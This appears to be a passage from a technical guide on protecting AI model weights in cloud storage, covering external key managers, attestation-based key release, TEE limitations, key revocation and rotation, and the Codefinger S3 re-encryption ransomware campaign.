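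All three claims are right about the root key, but a thief can steal the weights without it. Under server-side encryption, the storage service has both the data key and the weights in plaintext every time it answers an authorized read. A rogue employee with access to that service's memory could copy either. As jeremylem points out, a provider that has decrypted a file once to answer a request could have kept the plaintext.

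In the example, this happens 200,000 times whenever the whole fleet starts. Cloud providers say they have strong controls against such copying, and none of these sources reports a case of it. But these controls are the provider's own, and an external key doesn't add to them.

The proxy can't reliably detect a dishonest provider either, because AWS supplies the caller's name in each request and Google supplies the reason code. An insider able to forge a request from the KMS could name `model-loader` as the caller, and the proxy couldn't detect the forgery.

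The customer does gain the power to refuse decryption later. AWS called the proxy a kill switch when it launched XKS in 2022. Once the customer turns the proxy off, AWS can't unwrap any more data keys, although services can keep using keys they already have in memory. S3, for instance, keeps them for a few minutes if Bucket Keys are on. Once those keys are gone, nobody at AWS can read a stored weight file unless they kept a copy of its contents or its data key.

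Holding the keys outside AWS also matters for legal demands. Lance and Chuvakin mention the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities obtain data from American cloud providers, including data stored abroad. If a court orders AWS to hand over the weights and the developer's proxy refuses AWS's decryption request, AWS can produce only ciphertext, unless it has kept plaintext or data keys, which the order might also cover. The authorities can also go to the developer directly. Most leading AI developers are American and have to obey US courts anyway, so this protection is probably more useful to a foreign developer that uses an American cloud.

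An external key is most useful for a model that nobody is running, such as one the developer has retired or not yet released. S3 receives the plaintext during the upload, but the developer can then disconnect the key manager until someone needs the files. While it is disconnected, an attacker in the weights account, a rogue AWS employee or a court that orders AWS to hand over the files would get ciphertext at most. A model in daily use can't have this protection, because its replicas may need the key at any time.

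Client-side encryption reduces what the provider sees but doesn't hide everything. AWS supports it with XKS keys, so that S3 stores only ciphertext. However, the KMS still removes the inner layer of encryption from the data key and handles the key in plaintext. If the replicas run on AWS machines, the weights are also in the memory of computers that AWS owns. A developer can bypass the KMS by having the replicas request data keys directly from its own key manager, but the weights are still in the machines' memory. The next section covers hardware meant to protect that memory.

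### Throughput

An external key store can handle far fewer requests than the KMS. AWS's *Request quotas* gives a limit of 1,800 requests per second for each store, shared by all the accounts that use its keys. For ordinary symmetric keys, the limit in AWS's Northern Virginia region is 100,000 per second for each account. With the call counts worked out earlier for 100 replicas, the minimum times are:

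| How the replicas load the model | Key calls | Ordinary KMS key | External key store |
|---|---|---|---|
| From S3, one read per file | 200,000 | 2 seconds | 111 seconds |
| From S3, in ranges of 16 MB | 12.5 million | 125 seconds | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| Client-side encryption, one data key for the model | 100 | Under a second | Under a second |

A replica takes about 27 minutes to download 2 TB at 10 gigabits per second. If it reads each file in one request, it can make its key calls during the download, and the quota shouldn't slow it down. If it reads in 16 MB ranges, the fleet takes more than four times as long to start as the download alone would take. The KMS rejects requests above the quota, so the loading software also has to slow down and retry.

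AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether a customer can get this limit raised. A table marks it as fixed, but according to the text, AWS can adjust every request quota except the one for CloudHSM key stores. The developer should ask AWS before planning a fleet that would exceed the limit.

Another option is to divide the files among several external key stores, since each has its own quota and an account can have up to ten custom key stores per region. Ten stores would allow 18,000 requests per second and cut the 1 hour 56 minutes to about 12 minutes, if the key manager could handle that rate. Client-side encryption with one data key for the model is much simpler, and turning on Bucket Keys would also reduce the number of calls.

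### Delay

Each key call also takes time to travel to the key manager and back. AWS recommends a location with a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. A replica that read its 125,000 ranges one after another would spend 73 minutes just waiting for this round trip:

125,000 × 0.035 seconds = 4,375 seconds

With 16 requests running at once, the wait would fall to under five minutes. The key manager also has to process many requests at once. At 1,800 requests per second and 35 milliseconds each, about 63 are under way at any moment, or 450 if congestion raises the delay to 250 milliseconds.

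A slow response from an external key manager can also count as a failure. In its launch announcement, AWS said KMS stops working with a key manager whose delays are typically over 250 milliseconds. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* gives a stricter limit of 150 milliseconds for each call from a service such as Cloud Storage. Google explains that the limit keeps delays from spreading through other services, but it also turns an occasional slow response into a failed read.

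Even rare delays can cause many failed reads in a large fleet. If 1 call in 10,000 exceeds the time limit, about 20 reads fail when the 100 replicas on AWS read whole files, and 1,250 fail when they read in ranges. The loading software can retry failed reads, but a program that stops at the first error would rarely finish loading the model in ranges, because each replica would have about 12 failures.

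### Running the key manager

The developer also becomes responsible for keeping the root key available. Google advises running at least two replicas of the key manager, each with three or more machines, so that a replica can lose one machine during an update and another to a fault. For keys that serve several regions, it recommends two replicas in each of two locations, for a total of at least 12 machines. The replicas should not share a power supply, and the developer should update only one at a time and keep backup copies of the keys in several places.

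AWS also lists the building, the cooling and the network among the customer's duties. One of its product managers compared XKS to "running your own tunnel to oxygen" through a fragile path. If the key manager fails, replicas that need to load the weights can't start. Microsoft likewise doesn't guarantee availability beyond the point where Managed HSM calls the customer's proxy.

These duties cost more than the cloud service. At launch, AWS charged $1 a month for each root key, whether the key was inside or outside AWS, and Microsoft adds no surcharge during its preview. The customer also pays for the HSMs, the staff and any partner's license.

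AWS says that every customer who asked for external keys without legally needing them settled for keys inside AWS after considering the operating cost. AWS is a seller describing its own customers, and it probably prefers not to depend on equipment it doesn't run. But its advice to use XKS only for the most critical data also makes sense for an AI developer. Running at least six machines, or 12 across two locations, is hard to justify for ordinary company files but much easier for the weights of an unreleased model.

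## Releasing keys only to machines that prove what they run

Someone who steals the credentials of `model-loader`, the serving role in the example, can use any computer that can reach the KMS to request a data key. The developer can make stealing the key harder by having the KMS also check the requesting machine's software and hardware. The machine supplies signed evidence, called attestation, and gets the key only if the evidence matches values the developer approved in advance.

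### How the proof works

When a machine starts, a security chip or the processor itself computes a hash of each piece of software before it runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The hardware stores these hashes, called measurements, where later software cannot erase them, and signs them with a private key. Anyone who knows the approved measurements and trusts the hardware maker's signature can then check remotely whether the machine started the approved software.

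This would be of little use if another program on the same computer could copy the key once it arrived. Developers therefore combine attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of a TEE: even the host's operating system cannot read its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it is running. (Pattern Labs is a security company that now calls itself Irregular.)

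### NVIDIA's key-release flow

NVIDIA publishes a reference design for running a proprietary model on machines that someone else controls. According to NVIDIA's *Scope*, a developer can use it to deliver an encrypted model to a customer's site without giving the customer readable weights. A developer that rents cloud machines is in a similar position, because the cloud provider controls them.

The design uses a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which is a whole virtual machine inside TEE. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes these steps:

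1. The developer builds and signs an image, a file with all the software that the CVM will run. It also encrypts the weights and puts the key in its own KMS, with a policy on when to release it.
2. The operator configures the firmware and the GPU's confidential mode, then starts the CVM from the developer's image.
3. A program called a verifier sends the CVM a fresh nonce.
4. Software in the CVM collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU, along with measurements of the image, and ties all of it to the nonce.
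5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values.
6. The key broker, the part of the KMS that hands out keys, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result. It then sends the key into the CVM over an encrypted connection.
7. The CVM decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering users.

The verifier turns a machine away for any of six reasons, each of which blocks a different trick or mistake:

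| What the verifier rejects | What this could stop |
|---|---|
| Stale evidence | A thief replaying an answer recorded from a genuine replica |
| Unexpected firmware | A machine with altered firmware, or an old version with a known flaw |
| Unexpected measurements of the image | An image with an added program that copies the weights |
| Disabled security features | A machine started without the protection of its memory |
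| Revoked certificates or other supporting data | A chip whose maker no longer vouches for it |
| An unapproved GPU state | A GPU with its confidential mode turned off |

The system must withhold the key if any of the evidence fails to match, according to NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*. This is the safe choice, but a typo in the list of approved values can then stop every replica from starting.

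The image should contain very little. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits it to the inference server (the program that runs the model), the attestation software and a few supporting parts, with remote login turned off. Even the developer's engineers cannot log in to a replica to look for a fault unless they have arranged separate approval for emergency access.

Routine updates also take more work. A new GPU driver changes the measurements, so someone has to record and approve the new values before updated replicas can get the production key. While the developer updates its 100 replicas one by one, the policy has to accept both the old image and the new one. The developer should remove the old values as soon as the last replica is updated. Otherwise an attacker could start the old image and exploit a flaw that the update fixed.

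### Why the weights need client-side encryption

Attestation protects the weights only if the machine that proves what it runs is also the one that decrypts them. With server-side encryption, the storage service decrypts the weights, and on Google Cloud and Azure it sends them to any authorized reader, whatever software the reader's machine is running.

On AWS, the two methods conflict. When a request for a data key includes attestation, the KMS encrypts its response with a public key from the attestation evidence, and AWS states that only the private key inside the attested environment can decrypt it. If S3 made such a request for a replica, it could not read the data key it received, so it could not decrypt the file.

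The developer therefore has to use client-side encryption. Each replica sends its attestation evidence with the wrapped data key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

Encrypting the KMS's response also makes a stolen attestation document much less useful. A thief who copies one from a replica and sends it to the KMS with stolen credentials gets back a data key that only that replica can decrypt.

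### AWS, Google Cloud and Azure

AWS offers attestation for two kinds of machine. Nitro Enclaves are small isolated environments inside a rented virtual machine. They have processor cores and memory but no GPUs, so they suit a key server better than a large model. In September 2025, AWS extended attestation to whole virtual machines on EC2, its machine rental service, including those with GPUs and other AI chips (AWS, 2025). The developer builds an image with a reference measurement, and a virtual security chip called NitroTPM reports what the machine started.

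The key administrators then add the measurements to the key policy as conditions. In the example, the statement for `model-loader` would lose its S3 condition, as client-side encryption requires, and gain this:

```
"Condition": {
  "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": "<approved value>",
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR12": "<approved value>"
  }
}
```

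A platform configuration register (PCR) is where the chip stores a measurement. A sample policy from AWS requires both a particular role and matching PCR values, so a thief with the role's credentials also needs a machine that started from the approved image.

AWS recommends registers 4 and 12 for a standard start, and register 7 for Secure Boot, a feature that lets a machine start only signed software. Register 7 normally records the Secure Boot settings and signing keys, so one value can cover many images signed with the same key. This saves work at each update, but it may accept an old image with a known flaw.

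The conditions protect the key only if no other permission lets a caller avoid them. The default key policy contains such a permission, and AWS suggests changing it to cover every operation except `kms:Decrypt`. The changed permission still allows re-encryption, which AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* does not list among its operations, so the developer should deny it outright. Another policy statement can deny decryption, even to `model-loader`, whenever the measurements are missing or wrong.

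Google Cloud's version is Confidential Space. The developer packages its program as a container image, a standard format for software and the files it needs, and runs it in a confidential virtual machine. Google's attestation service checks the machine's evidence and issues a signed token that identifies the image. The key administrators can base permission to decrypt on the token's contents, so they can admit only one version of the program. The root key stays in Cloud KMS.

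With Azure's secure key release, by contrast, the root key itself leaves the vault or HSM. The developer must mark the key as exportable when creating it and attach a policy describing the TEEs allowed to receive it. An attestation service checks the machine's evidence and signs a token, and Azure then encrypts the key so that only that TEE can decrypt it. An attacker who later breaks into the TEE may get the root key, not just one model's data key. The developer can limit the damage by creating a separate exportable key for each model.

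| Design | Who checks the evidence | What the machine receives |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reference design | A verifier | The model's key |
| AWS | AWS KMS | A data key, encrypted for that machine |
| Google Confidential Space | Google's attestation service | Permission to have Cloud KMS unwrap data keys |
| Azure secure key release | An attestation service | The root key, encrypted for that TEE |

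In the three cloud services, the provider normally supplies both the machine and the verifier that checks its evidence. This works well against a thief with stolen customer credentials but less well against a dishonest provider. A developer worried about the provider would want to run the verifier and the key server elsewhere.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

A CPU's TEE doesn't automatically protect the weights once they move to the GPU. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, which sells language models, notes that prompts, weights and intermediate results all pass through GPU memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two broad ways to extend this protection to the GPU.

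The first uses a GPU with its own TEE, such as NVIDIA's H100. In the simplest form, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the rest of the computer passes along ciphertext it cannot read. Otherwise, the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU. The developer then has to trust both TEEs and the connection between them.

The second way is to attach an ordinary GPU to the CPU's TEE and either use hardware to block all other access to the GPU or treat the entire virtual machine as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not completely secure, because the weights travel from the CPU to the GPU unencrypted. Treating the entire virtual machine as the TEE also means trusting its operating system and every service running on it.

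A large model adds a further difficulty. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 2 TB model in the example needs at least 25 of them for a single replica:

2,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 25

Newer GPUs have more memory, but a replica would still need several. The verifier has to check each one, and the links between them can also carry confidential data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover the security of those links in their paper.

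### When approved code leaks the weights

Attestation shows which code a machine started, but not whether that code is safe. If the approved inference server has a debugging command that saves the weights to a file, an attacker can start a genuine replica, which will pass verification, and then run that command.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the code inside the TEE to use the weights only as inference requires. They suggest a small, general-purpose loader that works with many models and rarely changes, so reviewers have less to read. The loader should contain no secrets, because its image is normally unencrypted and anyone who obtains it can reverse-engineer it.

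Changing a setting can be as dangerous as changing code. Suppose the loader reads the address for its error reports from an unmeasured configuration file. An attacker who administers the serving account could replace the address with their own, and if the reports include pieces of memory, the attacker would receive some of the weights. The measurements would still match because they don't cover that file. NVIDIA's design avoids this by measuring any configuration that matters to the security policy.

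The check can also fail to detect an attack that exploits a flaw after startup, because the measurements describe the software that the machine loaded. For example, a specially written prompt could make the inference server run an attacker's instructions when the weights are already in memory, without changing the software in the image.

Attackers may also tamper with the software before anyone approves it. The computer that turns source code into the image is an attractive target because malicious code added there becomes part of the approved measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which two parties independently build the same source code and confirm that the results are identical. An attacker would then have to compromise both build systems in the same way. Reviewers can also compare the finished program with the source code, but this is harder to do thoroughly.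 Neither method detects flaws already in the source code or in outside software that both parties used.

A limit on outgoing data can contain the damage if these precautions fail. RAND's Security Level 4, meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, suggests capping all output from a protected installation at a small share of the weights' size per year, for example 5 percent. For the 2 TB model, this comes to:

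0.05 × 2 TB = 100 GB per year, or about 3.2 kilobytes per second

At that rate, copying the model would take 20 years. RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, so a thief could reduce the 16-bit weights to a quarter of their size and finish in five years. But if a token, the word fragment a language model produces at each step, takes about 4 bytes, the cap also limits all the users of that installation to a combined 800 or so tokens per second, which is too few for a popular product running from one data center. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

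### RAND's conditions for the key

Level 4 also calls for TEEs, and RAND sets three conditions for using them to protect model weights:

- The TEE has protection against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated inside the TEE and stored only there.
- The TEE runs only signed code that reviewers have specified and audited in advance. The code may output the model's response, but never the weights or their key.

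RAND wrote in 2024 that TEEs for GPUs did not meet the first condition and might not be ready for production. It included them anyway because the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed that they were important.

The second condition rules out most of the designs above, because their keys start in a KMS outside the TEE that runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key server, which shows why RAND is so strict.

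A cloud KMS is the most convenient option, but an attacker who takes over its administrator accounts can edit the key policy. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can delete the attestation condition from the policy.

If the developer runs a key server on its own machine, an intruder in the cloud account cannot edit the server's policy. But the developer has to build the server securely, protect its connection to the replicas, and verify attestation evidence correctly. Verification is easy to get wrong. For example, a verifier that checks the signature but not the nonce would accept evidence recorded earlier.

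The remaining place for the key is inside the TEE that runs the model, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's two highest levels effectively require. The key never has to leave, so no outside administrator can release it. But keeping the key between restarts is difficult because some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own. One workaround is to keep a TEE running all the time with the key in its encrypted memory, but a power failure could then destroy the only copy. That is a serious risk for an expensive model unless the developer has another protected copy of the weights.

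Even this arrangement protects the weights only after they are encrypted. If the developer trains the model on ordinary machines, a thief could steal the plaintext weights from those machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copies once the encrypted model is ready, or training the model inside a TEE.

They also propose keeping the key server offline except when a replica needs to load the weights. Like an external key manager, this suits only a model that rarely restarts.

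### What current accelerators lack

RAND's highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that includes engineers from AI companies, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. In the task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) find that current commercial accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) still fall short.

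NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which came after the H100, rely on a TEE in the CPU to protect memory and check code. An attacker who breaks the CPU's TEE may therefore also get access to the weights on the GPU. The draft proposes that the accelerator control access to its own memory, so that the host computer cannot override it even with full administrator rights. It also proposes a separate component inside the accelerator to hold keys, with an identity that the manufacturer fixes in the hardware.

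A compromised host can also steal weights by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Suppose an accelerator accepts one signed operation that moves a block of numbers within its memory and another that returns a block of results to the host. The host could use the first to copy some weights into the results area and the second to collect them. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

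The draft mentions two possible defenses. The accelerator could check that operations arrive in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the CPU. Or the developer could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them can leak the weights, alone or together. The second defense doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the developer's software more complicated. The draft lists as an open question whether either defense is feasible for ordinary training and inference.

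The draft also requires encryption on the links between accelerators and tamper protection around the computing cores, where the weights have to be in plaintext. Buyers are supposed to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned code. Hardware features take years to develop, so the task force urges AI companies to negotiate with chip makers now. The draft is a wish list from a group that wants stronger security, but its complaints about current hardware are specific enough for a buyer to check.

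### Physical attacks on TEEs

Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial TEEs are not built to resist physical attacks. In autumn 2025, academic researchers showed that such attacks had become cheap. All three attacks below use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket, so the attacker has to open a server.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Protection broken |
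|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX isolates a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. All three encrypt memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded this ciphertext while a processor was signing and worked out its private attestation key. Battering RAM instead redirects the processor to different memory locations, so it reads data the attacker chose.

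Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That position is fairly reasonable for a developer whose machines are in a guarded data center, because a thief with access to the cloud account that stores the weights cannot use it to insert a circuit board into a server.

A stolen attestation key is more worrying, because it doesn't have to come from the developer's server. A thief could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key, and use the key to sign false evidence that an ordinary computer is an approved TEE. TEE.fail also showed that forged CPU evidence can undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, because a verifier can no longer be sure the GPU belongs to a genuine protected machine.

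The thief would still need the encrypted weights and, if the design also checks identity, credentials for `model-loader`. The developer can also accept evidence only from individual chips that it knows are in its provider's data centers. On AWS, the evidence comes from Nitro hardware, which a thief can't just order from a computer dealer. These defenses all assume that nobody with access to the data center is working for the thief, and that assumption is weakest against the state-backed attackers that RAND's Level 4 is meant to address.

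### What AI developers have published

Anthropic has described its plans in the most detail. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a system the company was working on and describes the research as early. Most of the inference server would stay outside the trusted part so engineers could change it often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine would decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerator. The loader would run only programs that an automated build system had signed after several engineers reviewed them.

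A key server would give the loader the decryption keys only after checking its attestation. Anthropic was also considering letting outside parties validate the code and run their own key servers. Even a thief who compromised Anthropic's administrators might then be unable to approve a malicious loader.

Anthropic acknowledges a gap in the plan. The features for sharing encrypted memory between a computer and its accelerator were not yet well established, so Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. This would not meet the condition on physical attacks in RAND's standard.

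OpenAI proposed something similar in 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, the company's six suggested measures included accelerators that can prove they are genuine, and weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, asks for someone to match new hardware to the company's trusted-computing requirements. Both documents describe what OpenAI wants to build.

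OpenAI has described more ordinary controls for its existing research systems. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* mentions key management services for passwords and similar secrets, temporary access for researchers, and approval by several people for infrastructure changes. It also says OpenAI built special controls for unreleased weights. These measures reduce the number of people who can misuse a role, but they do not restrict a key to attested machines.

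Cohere comes closer to describing a product in use. It says in its documentation that Model Vault Encrypted runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses an Intel service to check the machines' attestation. The cloud provider therefore doesn't verify its own machines, but the customer still has to trust Intel.

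## Disabling, losing and destroying keys

A developer who discovers a break-in can disable the root key, and the KMS then stops unwrapping data keys. This soon blocks new reads of the 2,000 weight files, whoever requests them, but it does not affect data keys or weights that someone has already decrypted. A developer who loses the root key is locked out in the same way and may never recover the model.

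### Cutting off access during an intrusion

AWS says a disabled key becomes unusable right away, "subject to eventual consistency", meaning that the change usually takes a few seconds at most to reach all the servers involved, but sometimes several minutes. Disconnecting an external key store has the same effect on its keys, as AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains, and so does anything else that interrupts requests to the store's proxy. The developer can later re-enable the key or reconnect the store.

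Suppose a thief is using stolen credentials for `model-loader`, the serving role, when the developer disables the root key:

| What the replicas or the thief are using | After the root key is disabled | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| New reads from S3, without Bucket Keys | They fail | Already ended |
| New reads from S3, with a cached bucket-level key | They can continue for a limited time | S3 discards the cached key |
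| A disk volume attached to a machine | It keeps working | Detaching the volume |
| A client-side data key in memory | It still decrypts the files | Nothing, if the thief has copied it |
| Weights loaded into a replica | The replica keeps serving users | Stopping the replica |
| Weights the thief has downloaded | The thief keeps them | Nothing |

The developer can stop a role from reading files through a cached Bucket Key by also removing the role's permission to read them, which S3 still checks. For a disk volume, the developer has to detach it or shut down the machine it is attached to. AWS then removes the data key from the server's hardware, and nobody can reattach the volume until the root key works again.

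The developer should isolate the suspicious machines first and leave the others running, because a healthy replica shut down by mistake cannot reload the model while the root key is disabled. If it is clear which role the thief has stolen, the developer can move the healthy replicas to a spare role and block the stolen one. This keeps the root key available, but it requires policy changes in three accounts and is much faster if the spare role already exists.

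Microsoft says that revoking access to the root key also blocks access to all the files in an Azure Storage account. According to Microsoft, clients of Azure Elastic SAN, a network disk service, can no longer read or write once the key is disabled. An attached disk on AWS, by contrast, would keep working. Microsoft's *Azure Monitor customer-managed keys* describes a log service that keeps an unwrapped key in memory and contacts Key Vault periodically, so it may not detect a revocation until its next contact.

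On Google Cloud, disabling a key normally takes effect within about a minute but can take hours in exceptional cases. A thief copying at 10 gigabits per second could take the whole model in 27 minutes. A developer can estimate the delay on any of the three clouds by disabling a test key and timing how long reads continue.

### What rotation changes

Rotating a root key means replacing its key material, the secret number inside it, with a new one. On AWS, the KMS wraps new data keys with the new material but keeps the old material to unwrap existing ones. Rotation therefore does nothing for a model that is already in storage, although new files no longer depend on the old material. AWS concludes that rotation "doesn't provide any additional security benefits", which is slightly too strong, and offers it mainly for customers whose regulations require it.

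When a customer rotates the root key on Azure, the storage service wraps the account encryption key again with the new root key but does not re-encrypt the data. In both clouds, a thief who has obtained a data key can still use it after the rotation.

The developer in the example could go further in two ways, the quicker of which is to wrap the 2,000 existing data keys with a different root key. Amazon S3 has offered this since January 2026, according to AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026). The operation, `UpdateObjectEncryption`, usually takes milliseconds per file, regardless of size, because S3 leaves the encrypted weights where they are. It can also switch existing files to a Bucket Key without copying them.

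According to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*, the new root key must by default belong to the account that owns the bucket. A developer who keeps keys in another account of the same organization has to ask AWS Support to allow their use. The caller also needs permission to decrypt and re-encrypt, which the sample key policy denies to everyone except `model-loader`, so the developer would have to make a temporary exception for a migration role.

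The other way is to encrypt the weights again with new data keys. With server-side encryption, S3 can do this by copying each file, so the developer doesn't have to download anything. With client-side encryption, a machine has to download all 2 TB, decrypt the files, encrypt them with the new data key and upload them. At 10 gigabits per second, the download and the upload take 27 minutes each, or about 54 minutes in total if the machine doesn't do both at once. The developer then has to delete the old versions and backups, because the old data keys can still decrypt them.

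Re-encrypting the weights with new data keys helps against a thief who has stolen a key but not yet the ciphertext. It doesn't help if the thief has both, because the thief can already decrypt a copy of the same model.

### Deleting a root key by mistake

Permanently deleting a root key makes every file that depends on it unrecoverable, unless a usable copy exists elsewhere. Cloud providers therefore delay the deletion. AWS enforces a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which nobody can use the key but an administrator can cancel the deletion. Google Cloud waits 30 days by default before destroying a key.

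Azure's soft delete feature keeps a deleted key for 90 days by default. The security company Panther gives the possible range as 7 to 90 days. Purge protection prevents anyone from erasing the key before that time is up. Microsoft's *Configure customer-managed keys in the same tenant for a new storage account* says Azure Storage requires both settings for a vault that holds its root key. The requirement doesn't cover a vault used only for client-side encryption, so the developer should turn on purge protection there too.

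A waiting period helps only if someone notices before it ends that the key no longer works. With 100 replicas, a failed restart would probably reveal the mistake the same day. If the key belongs to a retired model that nobody loads, the mistake could go unnoticed until the key is gone. AWS lets the developer set an alarm for any attempt to use a key that is awaiting deletion, but the alarm will not go off if nobody tries to read the files.

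AWS now also shows when each key was last used. For most regions, these records begin on 23 April 2026, so a key with no recorded use may have been used before then. AWS warns that even a key that is constantly needed can appear unused, because a disk volume that stays attached for a year makes no further calls to the KMS.

AWS publishes a sample policy that forbids anyone to disable or delete a key used in the past 365 days. A developer protecting model weights should copy only the part about deletion, because the rest would prevent the security team from disabling the root key during an intrusion.

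### Losing an external key or a security domain

AWS's waiting period does not protect a key that the developer keeps outside AWS. If the developer's HSM fails and there is no backup, AWS says the data is unrecoverable. The developer can also lose the model if someone deletes the corresponding KMS key. Each data key has a second layer of encryption that only AWS can remove, and the developer cannot recreate the deleted KMS key, even with the external key.

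The security domain of an Azure Managed HSM, the encrypted file needed to restore the HSM from a backup, can be missing for years without any effect, because a working HSM continues to unwrap data keys without it. The loss becomes serious when the HSM is gone and the developer needs to rebuild it. A developer who discovers the loss while the HSM still works can move the weights to a root key in another HSM, so it is worth checking every few months that the file exists and that enough people still have the private keys needed to decrypt it.

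### An outage while replicas restart

Even if an external key manager loses no keys, replicas that restart while it is offline can't load the model. Suppose each of the 100 replicas restarts once every ten days on average. During an eight-hour outage, the developer would lose about three of them, which users might not notice.

The same outage during a software update could take the whole product offline, because an update restarts every replica. Automatically shutting down replicas at night to save money would cause a similar problem when they restart in the morning. The developer's deployment tools should test the key manager before shutting down a healthy replica, and stop all planned restarts if the test fails.

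Short key manager outages do less harm when the model is encrypted client-side with one data key. A replica calls the key manager once at the start, then can spend 27 minutes downloading without it. A replica that relies on S3 to decrypt each file needs the key manager throughout, so an outage in the twentieth minute can stop the download. Bucket Keys reduce this dependence.

### Codefinger and ransom by re-encryption

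Criminals can also use a cloud's encryption features to lock owners out of their data. On 13 January 2025, Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, published *Abusing AWS Native Services*, which reported the first known campaign of this kind on Amazon S3. Halcyon had identified two victims, neither of them its customers, and named the attacker Codefinger.

Codefinger used stolen or publicly exposed AWS credentials that could read and write files in S3. It had S3 encrypt the victims' files using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C), in which the caller sends a key with each request and S3 doesn't store it. Codefinger had generated the key on its own computer, and AWS logged only a kind of fingerprint of it, from which nobody could reconstruct the key. Codefinger also set the files to be deleted within seven days, and left notes demanding Bitcoin and warning the victims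 not to change permissions.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) noted that victims could restore their data if they had turned on versioning, which makes S3 keep the previous version of a file when someone overwrites it. Halcyon wrote that there was no known way to recover the data without paying, which was true of the re-encrypted files but not of any older copies victims had.

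AWS stressed that the attackers had valid credentials and had not exploited a flaw in its service. Its *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* says automatic defenses had already stopped a high percentage of attempts, but AWS could not reliably tell malicious requests from legitimate ones. AWS advised customers to replace long-lasting credentials with temporary ones, keep older versions and separate copies of their data, watch for unusual activity, and block SSE-C if they didn't need it.

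In November 2025, AWS announced that it would turn off SSE-C by default for new buckets. The change began on 6 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026). It also applied to existing buckets, but only in accounts that had no files encrypted with SSE-C. In its *Advanced notice*, AWS justified the decision by saying that KMS keys are more flexible and that few modern applications need SSE-C. The notice doesn't mention Codefinger, though the campaign seems likely to have played a part.

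The new default would have stopped a thief who, like Codefinger, had permission only to read and write files. It doesn't stop the attacker in the example, who administers the weights account. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can turn SSE-C back on. To prevent this, the developer can block SSE-C with a resource control policy, which an administrator of the weights account cannot edit.

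Attackers have alternatives to SSE-C. Trend Micro's *Breaking Down S3 Ransomware* describes re-encryption under a KMS key in the attacker's own account. Trend Micro considers the basic form unlikely, because the attacker must wait at least seven days to delete the key and AWS might intervene. It also describes versions that use imported or external keys, which would avoid the delay, but says nobody has seen them in real attacks. Datadog Security Labs reports that Azure customers can still supply their own keys with a request.

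### What a separate key account prevents

Codefinger's method required S3 to read each file before encrypting it again. If the weights are encrypted under a root key in the key account, that read fails because the attacker in the weights account has no permission to decrypt with the key. For the same reason, the attacker can't re-encrypt the files under their own KMS key or use `UpdateObjectEncryption` to rewrap the data keys.

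The attacker can still delete the files or overwrite them with random data. This may be enough for extortion, since the attacker can claim to have kept a copy. The developer can check that claim against the key account's log. If the log shows decryptions only by healthy replicas, the attacker probably has no readable weights to sell back or publish.

Client-side encryption alone is weaker here. The attacker can read the ciphertext without the root key and encrypt it again, and the developer can't remove that outer layer with the root key. The developer can prevent this by also using server-side encryption with a root key in the key account, so that the attacker can't read even the ciphertext. This doesn't work on Google Cloud or Azure, where the storage service decrypts ordinary reads for the attacker even if the server-side root key is in another project or subscription.

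Elastic, a company that makes log-analysis software, has a detection rule called *AWS S3 Object Encryption Using External KMS Key*, which flags files encrypted with a key from a different account. Every normal upload of weights in the example would match it. The developer should exclude the one approved root key and keep the alert for all others.

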